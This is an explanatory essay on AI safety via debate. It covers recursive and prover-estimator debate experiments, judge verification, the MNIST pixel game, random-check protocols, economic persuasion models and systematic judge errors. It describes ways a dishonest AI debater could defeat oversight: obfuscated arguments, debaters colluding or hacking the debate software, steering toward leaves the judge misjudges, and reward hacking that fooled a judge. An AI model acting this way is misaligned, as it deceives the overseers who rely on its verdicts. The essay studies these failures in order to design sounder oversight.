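Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would have found a flaw if one existed. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, so an unsuccessful search for a mistake in a proof is some evidence that the proof is correct. But a mathematician can't tell which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake in an argument that depends on this is much weaker evidence. A protocol that could distinguish these cases could accept some long arguments even if they were unstable.

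In another comment on the post, Jacob Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so checking the mathematics would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

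### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles and found that neither model learned its role reliably. Alice defended an answer to a multiple-choice question, and Bob estimated the probability of her subclaims. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset with passages several thousand words long. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

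Most of the reported training used a 1-billion-parameter model in each role. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth round, following the advice to let Bob adapt first. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was usually negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's.

Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not solve the problem. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Bob gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though he could read the passage.

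Guan and Hou say their results do not refute prover-estimator debate, but they argue that the failure is structural, because good incentives don't ensure that training will find the right strategies. This concern is reasonable, especially since the theorem doesn't include a method for finding Bob's strategy. But they also list the small size of their models as a likely cause, and their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

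Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training Bob directly on stronger models' answers to subclaims, rather than on the points he wins and loses against Alice. The stronger models' answers were unreliable, which made it harder for both Alice and Bob to learn.

Training has gone better with a simpler kind of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments in which Alice proposes a solution to a maths problem, Bob criticises it and a language model judges the exchange. When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge and her accuracy eventually fell, but with Bob it reached a higher peak and then levelled off. These debates had no recursion or probability estimates, so they don't test the prover-estimator theorem.

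Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation either, and their debates were too shallow to allow much of it. They propose getting reliable verdicts on the leaf questions and training Bob to give accurate probabilities before trying deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

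## What has the judge verified when the debate ends?

At the end of a recursive debate, the judge answers one small leaf question, but the user wants to know whether the original claim is true. In the debate about 100-bit primes, the judge tests one number out of about 10³⁰ and then gives a verdict about all of them.

### From the leaf question to the original claim

Suppose Alice correctly claims that there are 6 primes below 16. Bob disputes one half of the range after another until only the number 13 is left. The judge tests 13, finds that it is prime and declares Alice the winner. There are three things the judge might now claim to have verified:

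- **The leaf statement is true.** The judge has tested 13 directly.
- **Bob lost under the rules.** The judge has seen that Alice's counts added up in every round and that the number Bob ended on was prime, as she said.
- **The original claim is true.** The judge has not counted the primes, so this is an inference.

The debate could have ended in much the same way if Alice had falsely claimed 7 primes and Bob had disputed a half that she had counted correctly. To get from Bob's defeat to the truth of Alice's claim, the judge has to assume that Bob would have won if the claim were false. That assumption has several parts:

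| Premise | How it could fail in the prime debate | Can the judge check it from the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are sound, so a false claim always gives Bob a way to win | The rules don't require Alice's two counts to add up to her total | No, but someone can prove it in advance |
| Bob is competent enough to find the winning moves | Bob doesn't know which half contains the false count | No |
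| Bob is motivated to make those moves | Bob gains something by letting Alice win | No |
| The judge answers the leaf question correctly | The judge believes that 15 is prime | No, but the judge can test the number again |

If Alice loses, the judge has to make the same assumptions about her. Suppose she claims the correct total of 6 but carelessly says that each half contains three primes, when one contains four and the other two. Bob can then lead the debate to a false statement, and she loses even though her total is correct.

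The judge can verify some claims without assuming anything about the loser. If Alice names a delivery route under 100 kilometres, the judge can check it directly. But if she says that no such route exists, the judge has to rely on Bob's failure to name one.

### When silence counts as evidence

In the game with the hidden photo of a cat or a dog, Irving and colleagues let each debater reveal only one pixel during the debate. Alice can describe the colour of any other pixel in words. If she lies about one, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is telling the truth, and the judge learns the pixel's colour without seeing it.

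This works only if Bob can see the photo and wants to win. The same is true of every undisputed statement in a debate. Economists model similar inferences by listeners who can check only part of what they hear.

Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies its opponent can't refute. Their main remedy is to use the same model for both debaters. They also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

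Even two copies of the same model may not be evenly matched, because speaking first or second can be an advantage. Designers can measure this advantage over many debates, and could then have both debaters speak at once, run each debate in both orders, or give one side a points bonus, as in Go. But being as strong as Alice doesn't make Bob competent at every question. When Alice presents an obfuscated argument, neither of them can find the flaw.

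The zero-sum scoring is meant to motivate Bob. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. The debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together. A very capable Alice might also hack the debate software so that both sides always win. A judge who sees only the transcript could not distinguish these cases from a debate in which Bob looked for a flaw and found none.

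The judge's instructions also affect what a verdict means. Under the 2018 rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who sees a debater's weak argument refuted may still believe that debater's more emotionally convincing one. The judge would then have to award the win to the other debater, whose answer they still doubt.

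Brown-Cohen and Kenton instead ask the judge whether Alice's answer is correct. In one version of their maths experiment, the judge reads only Alice's side, and Bob wins if her answer is wrong. But the judge is also instructed to mark a solution incorrect if it cites an advanced theorem without proving it. A verdict of "incorrect" can therefore mean that the answer is wrong or that Alice left out a proof.

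### Checking a proof without understanding it

The debate about a proof thousands of pages long is a harder test because the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean. Alice accepted everything before Lemma 23.8 when she called it the first mistake, so Bob can rely on an earlier theorem without defending it.

Suppose the dispute comes down to the free functor, and Alice denies that it is unique after accepting the three statements that imply its uniqueness. The judge can see that she is wrong, and would see it just as easily if invented words replaced the mathematical terms.

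| Conclusion | Why the judge accepts it |
|---|---|
| The free functor is unique if the three agreed statements are true | The judge has checked the inference |
| The three agreed statements are true | Neither debater disputed them |
| Lemma 23.8 is not the first mistake | Alice's objection to it failed |
| The whole proof is correct | Alice would have named a real mistake if there were one |

The judge has directly verified only the first row. Mathematicians would qualify one of the agreed statements, because left adjoints are unique only "up to isomorphism", meaning there can be several with the same structure. If both debaters leave this out, the judge has no way of noticing. Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

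The last row requires the largest assumption. Alice's defeat shows that she was wrong about Lemma 23.8, but she could have overlooked a mistake 500 pages later. To conclude that the proof is correct, the judge has to trust that Alice searched thousands of pages well and wanted to find an error.

### Evidence that neither debater can fake

In their experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, Irving and colleagues gave the judge evidence it could rely on without trusting either debater. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them.

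The judge had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, and gave each of the ten digits a score. A search program chose the debaters' moves by simulating 10,000 continuations for each move, and it could query the judge without limit. Both debaters were therefore strong, equally able and trying to win.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate without commitment | Honest debater's win rate with commitment |
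|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment means that the dishonest debater names a false digit before anyone reveals a pixel. Suppose the image shows a 4. Without commitment, the dishonest debater wins if the judge gives the highest score to any other digit. If the first few pixels could also belong to a 9, it can reveal more pixels that suggest a 9, or switch to a 7 if they look more like that. In the six-pixel game, the honest debater has only three pixels to rule out the other nine digits.

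If the dishonest debater has committed to 9, the honest debater can use all three pixels to distinguish a 4 from a 9. Irving and colleagues explain that declaring an argument in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover. Alice makes the same kind of commitment when she names the first mistake in a proof.

With commitment, the judge compares only two digits in each debate instead of choosing among ten. But the honest debater had to be able to beat all nine possible lies about an image, because the researchers tested each lie and counted the image as a loss if any of them worked.

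Commitment also made the order of play less important. In the six-pixel game without commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when moving second and 67.4% when moving first. With commitment, it won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

The dishonest debater still won on 11.1% of images in the six-pixel game, even though every pixel was real. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9.

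Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them. To prove that a 5 isn't an 8, the honest debater would need to show a blank space where an 8 has ink. The rules kept some of the decisive evidence out of the debate, so verifying each piece of revealed evidence was not enough.

### A fast algorithm with failure states

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski models a person as "a poly-time algorithm, but one with failure states", whereas the 2018 theorem assumes an error-free judge.

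In the comments on his post, Demski gave the example of someone who asks an AI system for a short travel route. The person can add up distances correctly, but approves any route the system calls "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking it. Demski admitted this was a little absurd, but said experiments had found similar effects.

Demski argues that, with such a judge, one statement from Alice is no longer enough to solve NP problems. She has no reason to look for a short route if she can win by calling a long one "peaceful".

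Bob's reply is then useful because he can point out that the judge never checked the distance. Demski sees the later rounds of a debate as a way to correct the judge's errors rather than to extend what the judge can compute. He thinks the natural argument for debate reaches only about as far as NP. He doesn't rule out PSPACE, but he is unsure of the argument for it.

Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Demski's post that the problem arises only because the judge must decide. If the judge could answer "I don't know", and the debaters then got no reward or split it equally, he thought one statement would again be enough for NP. He added that the comparison with complexity classes was never meant to suggest that people could carry out every polynomial-time algorithm faithfully.

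Shah's suggestion helps only if the judge notices that an argument is confusing. The person who hears "peaceful" and feels certain would never answer "I don't know". After Demski gave this example, Shah said he understood why one statement might not be enough. He proposed that the judge always ask for the best objection to an argument before accepting it, which gives Bob a role again.

Demski also doubts that people would judge the way the PSPACE result requires. The judge has to assume that at least one debater is honest, and so accept Alice's claims about huge computations until Bob refutes them. A judge who instead assessed each statement on its merits would finish the 100-bit debate knowing that one number was prime, but with almost no reason to believe Alice's total.

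In Demski's own version of debate, the judge assesses every statement separately. This version assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that the judge can understand. A debater who makes a convincing objection gains one point, and the opponent loses two. The opponent loses no further points by conceding.

The penalty is meant to stop debaters from defending lies, but it can also discourage honest objections. Suppose Bob has a valid objection that will convince the judge, but he expects Alice to find a misleading reply 60% of the time. On average he would gain 1 point and lose 1.2 by objecting, so he does better to concede. The judge sees Alice make a claim and Bob concede, which is also what the judge would see if her claim were true.

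After his discussion with Shah, Demski added a note saying that he had not given much of an argument for this scoring system. He also accepted a larger problem, which is that the judge cannot tell whether both debaters are honest if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply.

### Admitting ignorance

A debater can also argue that a question is too hard to settle, as with the board game that lasts more than 100 moves. Irving and colleagues fear that without this option, a debate over a hard question would produce a wrong answer that looks like any other answer.

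In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank with confidence. Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that settles the matter. Alice could reply with an advantage of Alaska that the judge cannot weigh against Bob's.

If Alice wins this debate, the judge has learned that Bob couldn't settle the question in the turns he had, but not which destination is better. A better debater might have settled it, or Bob might have with more time.

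A statement can also be true when nobody has evidence for it. In the comments on his post, Demski asked what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if the answer was fish, no debater could support it. Shah replied that the honest answer would be that the available information doesn't settle the question. Anyone who disagreed would fail to give a better answer.

Irving and colleagues say designers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. The opposite problem is harder to detect, because Alice might answer confidently when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob might be unable to win by pointing this out. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable, but warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

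Some experiments don't allow debaters to admit ignorance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the instructions forbid the AI debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Because they must defend the statement whether or not it is true, the judge can't treat their persistence as a sign that it is.

### Replacing the opponent with random checks

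*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a method in which a person questions a single language model about a fixed claim, so it doesn't rely on a competent opponent. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have succeeded. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says.

The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser first writes a complete list of requirements, such as "no speaker has two sessions at once". In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and at least one fails, each check has at least a 1% chance of picking a failed requirement.

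The organiser may also make mistakes. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check in practice is then at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

An evidence score starts at 1, and each successful check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest allowed chance of accepting a false claim. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

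With 100 requirements, a *δ* of 5% and an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly, *q̄* is 0.991. The organiser needs 332 successful checks to accept the schedule. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a given conflict 1% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent.

In a debate, a competent Bob could find the conflict and point to it, so the organiser would need only one comparison. The random method does not assume that Bob is competent and motivated, but in this example it requires hundreds of checks.

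Random checks are more efficient when each one is likely to expose an error. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Freivalds' check multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random column of numbers and compares the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In a worked example by Zhang and colleagues, five of these checks limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%. The limit is 6.2% when a person does the whole multiplication by hand, because they may make a mistake. The figures for human reliability in this example are assumed, not measured.

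The debate by Li and colleagues falls between these two approaches because Bob follows a prescribed procedure to pick subclaims at random. The procedure uses only Alice's answers and the agreed rule for combining them, so a program could in principle check Bob's calculation or do his part itself.

Long reviews also make it harder to accept a true claim. Zhang and colleagues guarantee acceptance only with the probability that, in every round, the model answers adequately and the person makes no mistakes. Even if the model always answers adequately, an organiser who gets 90% of checks right has less than a one in a quadrillion chance of getting 332 checks right in a row. To guarantee a true schedule a 90% chance of acceptance, the organiser could make at most about one mistake in 2,800 checks.

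Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether people can be this reliable. An average success rate wouldn't show it, because the model might present accurate records in a way that makes them unusually hard to compare. The guarantee covers only the claim that the organiser checks, so the schedule can pass every check and still not work if the records of a speaker's availability are out of date.

Even when *δ* is 5%, more than 5% of accepted claims can be false. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 schedules contain a conflict. A method that accepts 5% of these and 90% of the others would accept 45 bad schedules and 90 good ones, so a third of the accepted schedules would be bad. Soundness in a debate has the same limitation, since it describes how often false claims win rather than what share of winning claims are false.

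Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another freely, without any checks of known strength. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, compared with 25.0% of the correct ones.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same test, it accepted 36.9% of the wrong answers and 73.5% of the correct ones. So whether acceptance after questioning was a sign that an answer was correct depended on the pair of models.

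## What should a listener believe who can check only part of the evidence?

A listener who can check only part of the evidence should also consider what each speaker would have shown if they could. Economists have studied this kind of inference since at least the 1980s, using examples such as trials, lobbying and job applications. In many of their models, speakers can leave facts out but can't fake them, like the debaters in the MNIST experiment, who could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them.

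### When hiding a fact doesn't help

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that the answer depends on how sophisticated and well informed the listener is and how strongly the parties' interests conflict.

Suppose the seller of a flat has a surveyor's report that rates its condition from 1 to 5. The seller can withhold the report but can't alter it. A sophisticated buyer reasons that a seller with a 5 would show it, so if the seller shows nothing, the rating is 4 or lower. But then a seller with a 4 would show it too, and so on down the scale, until silence can only mean a 1. The buyer learns the rating without needing a second speaker.

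A buyer can learn from the seller's silence only if they know that the report exists and that the seller wants the flat to look good. A buyer who has never heard of surveys learns nothing from it. Competition may not help this buyer either, because a second seller in the same building might be hiding the same damp. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough for a listener who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

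Checking part of the evidence can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a neighbour also has a copy of the seller's report and wants the sale to fall through. The seller will show the report if the rating is high, and the neighbour will show it if the rating is low, so the buyer only has to read what they produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that at least one speaker wants the truth known, whatever it is.

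Competition can also make up for a listener's lack of sophistication when the listener is trying to advance the parties' welfare. Milgrom and Roberts find that in other settings the listener needs both competition and "a sophisticated skepticism".

Debaters in a zero-sum game have opposed interests by design. But a judge may have time for only a few of the facts, while the buyer can read the whole report.

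### Five reports and time for two

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener who can hear only two of five facts. One of their examples is an argument about which of two television channels is better. For each weekday, an expert has written a report recommending one channel, and the listener wants the channel that is better on most days. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. They have both read all five reports, but the listener has read none.

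Each report could favour either channel, which gives 32 equally likely combinations. Each debater can cite only reports that support their own side and can't misquote them. Before the debate, the listener chooses a rule for deciding who wins, aiming for one that gives the wrong winner in as few of the 32 combinations as possible.

Counting arguments is almost useless here. If each debater cites at most one report, the count is tied unless only one of them has a report to cite. A listener who breaks ties by tossing a coin makes 15 mistakes on average, compared with 16 for a listener who always chooses channel A.

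Better rules depend on which days the debaters cite. If only Alice speaks and any two favourable reports let her win, she wins wrongly in the 10 combinations where exactly two days favour her. The listener can reduce these errors by dividing the week into two groups, Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, and requiring both reports to come from the same group. If three or more days favour channel A, at least two of them are in the same group, so Alice still wins whenever she should. She wins wrongly in only four combinations.

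Glazer and Rubinstein find the smallest possible number of mistakes for each format:

| Format | Fewest mistakes in 32 combinations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob each cite one report at the same time | 5 on average | 15.6% |
| Alice cites two reports and Bob says nothing | 4 | 12.5% |
| Alice cites one report, then Bob replies with one | 3 | 9.4% |

A second debater therefore helps only if he hears the first argument before replying. The following rule achieves three mistakes:

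| Alice cites | Bob wins by replying with | Alice can win this way if channel A is better on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday and Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday and Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday and Friday |

Alice wins wrongly if her only good days are Monday and Tuesday, or Wednesday and Thursday. She loses wrongly if her good days are Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because Bob can answer Monday with Tuesday, and Wednesday or Friday with Thursday. In the other 29 combinations, the right channel wins.

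### Why a reply's weight depends on what it answers

Suppose Alice cites Monday and Bob replies with Wednesday. Taken alone, these reports cancel out, since each covers one day. But under this rule, Bob would have won by citing Tuesday if it had favoured him, so Tuesday must favour Alice. The listener thus learns about three days from two reports. Channel A leads by two days to one and has a 75% chance of being better overall.

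If Bob had replied with Tuesday, the chance that channel A was better would have been only 20%. Both replies contain the same amount of information about the channels, but one also shows that Bob had nothing better to say.

The same two reports can even favour whoever speaks first. Neither the Monday report nor the Wednesday report counts as an answer to the other, so Alice wins if she gives either one and Bob replies with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule for this problem violates the principle, which seems natural, that one of the two arguments must be stronger.

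In a simpler case, from earlier work by Fishman and Hagerty, a single speaker can show only one of several equally informative signals. The listener does best to put the signals in a fixed order and expect the speaker to show the first favourable one. If the speaker shows the third signal, the listener can then infer that the first two were unfavourable.

Glazer and Rubinstein also asked students at Tel Aviv University which arguments they would use. When an opponent had cited Tuesday's report, 69% of 58 students preferred to reply with Wednesday's report over Thursday's. In another question, the debate was about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Half of a group of 38 students chose Manila to answer bad news from Bangkok, although they could also have chosen Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. In a second group of 62, 78% chose Brussels to answer an opponent who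 cited Amsterdam.

Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a reply that skips the obvious choice sounds like an admission. Someone who answers Bangkok with Cairo instead of Manila seems to concede that the news from Manila is bad too. They say more experiments are needed. The students were choosing arguments rather than judging them.

A real listener is also unlikely to use the rule in the table, because it is hard to justify in ordinary language. Suppose the listener can distinguish only between cities in the Far East and cities elsewhere. The best alternating debate then requires Bob to answer each city with another from the same group, and it produces seven mistakes. Letting Alice speak alone, with the same two groups, produces only four. A second debater can therefore make the verdict less reliable if the listener needs a simple rule.

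As with the hidden photo, the inference from Bob's silence also requires that he has seen the evidence, in this case all five reports.

### Letting the debaters make claims

The three remaining mistakes result both from what the debaters may say and from how much the listener can hear. Suppose Alice may claim that channel A is better on three particular days, and Bob wins if he produces a report showing that channel B is better on one of them. The listener reads at most one report and never makes a mistake. If channel A is better on only two days, any list of three must include a false claim, which Bob can expose.

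Allowing concessions is also enough, even if the debaters still can't say anything false. In the combination where Alice wrongly loses, Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour her. Under another of Glazer and Rubinstein's rules, she can concede Thursday, and Bob must then show that Monday, Wednesday or Friday favours him, which he can't do, so Alice wins.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study how much speakers must be able to prove. They look for rules that a listener can use to reach full and correct conclusions while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the listener knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, "surprisingly little provability is needed". An earlier version, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), concludes that speakers can reveal everything in equilibrium even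 when they can prove very little.

In the 1995 model, as Glazer and Rubinstein describe it, a speaker can make claims and present evidence against an opponent's claims. The listener believes one particular speaker unless someone refutes that speaker's claim. The judge in the debate about prime numbers treats Alice's counts in much the same way.

### One speaker and one check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who hears one speaker and can check one fact. For example, an employer may have time to phone only one of an applicant's two previous employers. The applicant wants the job in any case, but the employer wants to hire only someone who did well in both previous jobs.

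Consider three possible applicants. One did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and another only in the second. All three say they did well in both. The employer has three options:

- If the employer rejects the claim, the applicant who did well in both jobs loses out.
- If the employer phones the first workplace, the applicant who did well only there gets the job.
- If the employer phones the second workplace, the applicant who did well only there gets the job.

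Choosing between these options at random only spreads the mistakes around. If *µ* is the probability of a wrong decision about each applicant, then

*µ*(both) + *µ*(first only) + *µ*(second only) ≥ 1.

Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. If these are the only possible applicants and are equally likely, the employer is wrong at least a third of the time.

An error rate of one third is also the worst case for any problem with two facts. Let *δ* be the share of applicants who deserve the job. Rejecting everyone is wrong with probability *δ*. Checking one randomly chosen part of the applicant's claim is wrong with probability at most (1 − *δ*)/2. For any *δ*, at least one of these two probabilities is a third or less.

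Listening to the applicant can help even though the employer knows the applicant may be lying. Suppose each job has a performance score between 0 and 1, all pairs of scores are equally likely, and the employer wants the two scores to add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores the applicant and phones the first workplace, the best rule is to require a score of at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If the applicant can choose which workplace the employer phones, the best rule is to require a score of at least 2/3, which reduces the error rate to a sixth.

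In some problems, the listener makes the fewest errors by choosing at random what to check. Suppose an applicant has had three previous jobs and was equally likely to do well or badly in each, and the employer wants at least two good results. The applicant claims to have done well in two of the jobs, and the employer phones one of those two at random. An applicant with only one good result passes half the time. This is the only mistake the employer makes, so the overall error rate is 3/16, or about 19%. Without random choice, the lowest possible error rate is 25%.

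In all these examples, the employer would make no mistakes if helped by a rival who knew the truth and wanted the applicant to fail. The applicant would state a result for every job, and the rival would name one for the employer to check. An undeserving applicant has to exaggerate at least one result, so a single phone call would expose the exaggeration. Bob helps the lawyer in the same way when he points to the one bad clause in a contract of 10,000 clauses.

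The employer is also supposed to choose a rule in advance and keep to it, which could be a problem if hearing the applicant's claim gave the employer a reason to break it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for problems with two facts and a finite number of possible applicants, there is an optimal rule that the employer has no reason to break.

In the example with three equally likely applicants, the claim "I did well in both jobs" gives the employer no information, because all three make it. The employer is wrong a third of the time whether they reject the claim or phone either workplace, so they can't gain by changing the plan.

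In *Selected Facts*, a later analysis of a related game, the speaker does not always reveal the strongest fact in her favour, even in the equilibrium that is best for her. The listener therefore has to consider that she may be understating her case.

### How the economic models differ from the complexity proofs

The complexity proofs are about how the judge's work grows as questions get longer. They are of little use for a question with only five facts, because a judge could read all five. The economic models give the lowest possible error rate for a small problem with a strict limit on what the listener can hear or check. These error rates are useful for comparing debate formats, but the exact figures don't apply to larger problems.

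The economic error rates also depend on prior probabilities, or how likely each possibility is before anyone speaks. The best alternating debate about television channels is wrong 9.4% of the time only if all 32 combinations are equally likely. If channel A is usually better on Monday and Tuesday but on no other day, the same rule is usually wrong. Soundness in the complexity proofs doesn't depend on prior probabilities, because it has to hold for every false claim.

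With perfect play, the judge in the 2018 theorem never makes a mistake, whereas the listeners in the best-known economic examples can't avoid some. The difference comes from the setup rather than the debaters' ability. In the 2018 debate, the debaters can make any claim and each has an opponent. Alice and Bob know everything about the five reports, but the rules stop them from making claims about reports they don't cite. The job applicant can make any claim but has no opponent.

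Finally, the judge in a complexity proof is an algorithm, so it will follow its rule. Economists model a listener who might reconsider. This is closer to the human judge Demski describes, who may not follow the rule that the PSPACE result requires.

### When the speaker is the one with limits

In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012), the listener can't check any facts, but the speaker is bad at inventing lies. Simon's idea of bounded rationality therefore applies here to the speaker, not the listener.

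The listener publishes a set of conditions that the speaker's answers must meet. A speaker whose true answers don't meet them all looks for a condition those answers break, then changes the answer that the condition requires changing. For example, a hiring committee wants candidates with consistent preferences among three plans, *a*, *b* and *c*. It asks them to compare the plans two at a time and publishes four conditions that together allow only rankings where *b* is first or last.

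A candidate who ranks the plans *a*, *b*, *c* breaks the condition that anyone who prefers *a* to both other plans must also prefer *c* to *b*. The candidate can see from this that *b* and *c* need to be swapped, and the new answers pass. The candidate has lied, but the committee gets the result it wants because the candidate's true preferences were consistent.

Another candidate prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, which is inconsistent. Under the condition that these answers break, the candidate should prefer *a* to *c* instead. That correction produces the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, which fails. The candidate can't pass, because the model doesn't allow a second correction based on the new answers.

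The committee accepts every consistent candidate and rejects every inconsistent one without verifying any answers. But a fully rational candidate could work out an acceptable ranking from the published conditions and pass regardless of their real preferences. An AI debater with the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes could do the same.

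## What if the judge makes systematic mistakes?

Adding judges corrects random mistakes, but not a systematic mistake that all the judges share. If eleven judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 98.8% of the time. If a shared bias leads all eleven to make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

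Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. In the last row of this table, each judge is right 90% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth:

| How the judges err | One judge is right | The majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with the same risk on every question | 80% | 98.8% |
| All on the same questions | 80% | 80% |
| Independently, but some questions mislead most of them | 80% | 84.9% |

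On the misleading questions, voting makes the verdict less accurate. The majority of eleven judges is right 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, includes a formula for how shared errors weaken a vote. Suppose each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *e*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*. The variance of the share of wrong votes is then proportional to

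*e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*.

If *r*, the correlation between judges' errors, is 0.2, eleven judges reduce the variance only as much as 3.7 independent judges would, and no number of judges can reduce it more than five independent judges would.

### How a debater can use a rare mistake

In a tree of a million leaf questions, a judge who is wrong about 0.1% of them is wrong about 1,000. If the debate reached a leaf at random, the judge would decide wrongly once in 1,000 debates on average, but the debaters influence which leaf it reaches.

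In the prime debate, a judge who is wrong about a single number could let Alice win with a false total. Bob can use the same mistake against a true total by disputing, in each round, the half that contains that number. A judge who is right about 99.9% of numbers can therefore give the wrong verdict in every debate on the question.

Random errors don't give Bob this opportunity. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of misjudging any given number, Bob's chance of winning is 0.1% whichever number he steers the debate to.

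The recursive debate by Li and colleagues makes this kind of steering harder, because Bob has to pick subclaims at random with prescribed probabilities. But Alice still decides how to split the claim, so she can try to build her argument from questions the judge gets wrong.

People make mistakes that a debater could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks moved human verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

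### The UK AI Security Institute's model

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving writes human judgement as a function

*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*,

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of answers, and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For the question "Is this clause acceptable?", *H* might return 70% yes and 30% no. If the clause is acceptable, the 30% is random error, and asking more people will reveal the majority view. If the clause is not acceptable, most people are wrong, and asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

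Debate is a shortcut for a procedure that would take too long to run in full, such as expanding every branch of an argument and asking people about every leaf. The proofs assume that the full procedure would give a safe answer using people's real judgements, including their errors. Irving considers this a strong assumption. He starts with a procedure that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, and looks for a way to protect it against systematic ones.

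He states the assumption that people make few mistakes, in unknown places, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution *μ*:

P(*H* is wrong about *x*) ≤ *ε*.

If *ε* is 0.1%, people are wrong about at most one in 1,000 of the questions drawn from *μ*. Irving hopes that designers can deal with known errors by other means.

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Irving adds the following rule:

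1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he will reject the human answer.
2. A question drawn from *μ* may fall in this set with probability at most *ε*.
3. If the debate puts one of these questions to a person, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction *ε* of questions.

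This protects the judge from false claims. If Irving's assumption is correct, Bob's allowance covers every question that people get wrong. He can reject exactly the wrong answers and replace them with the right ones, and the debate then continues as if people never made mistakes.

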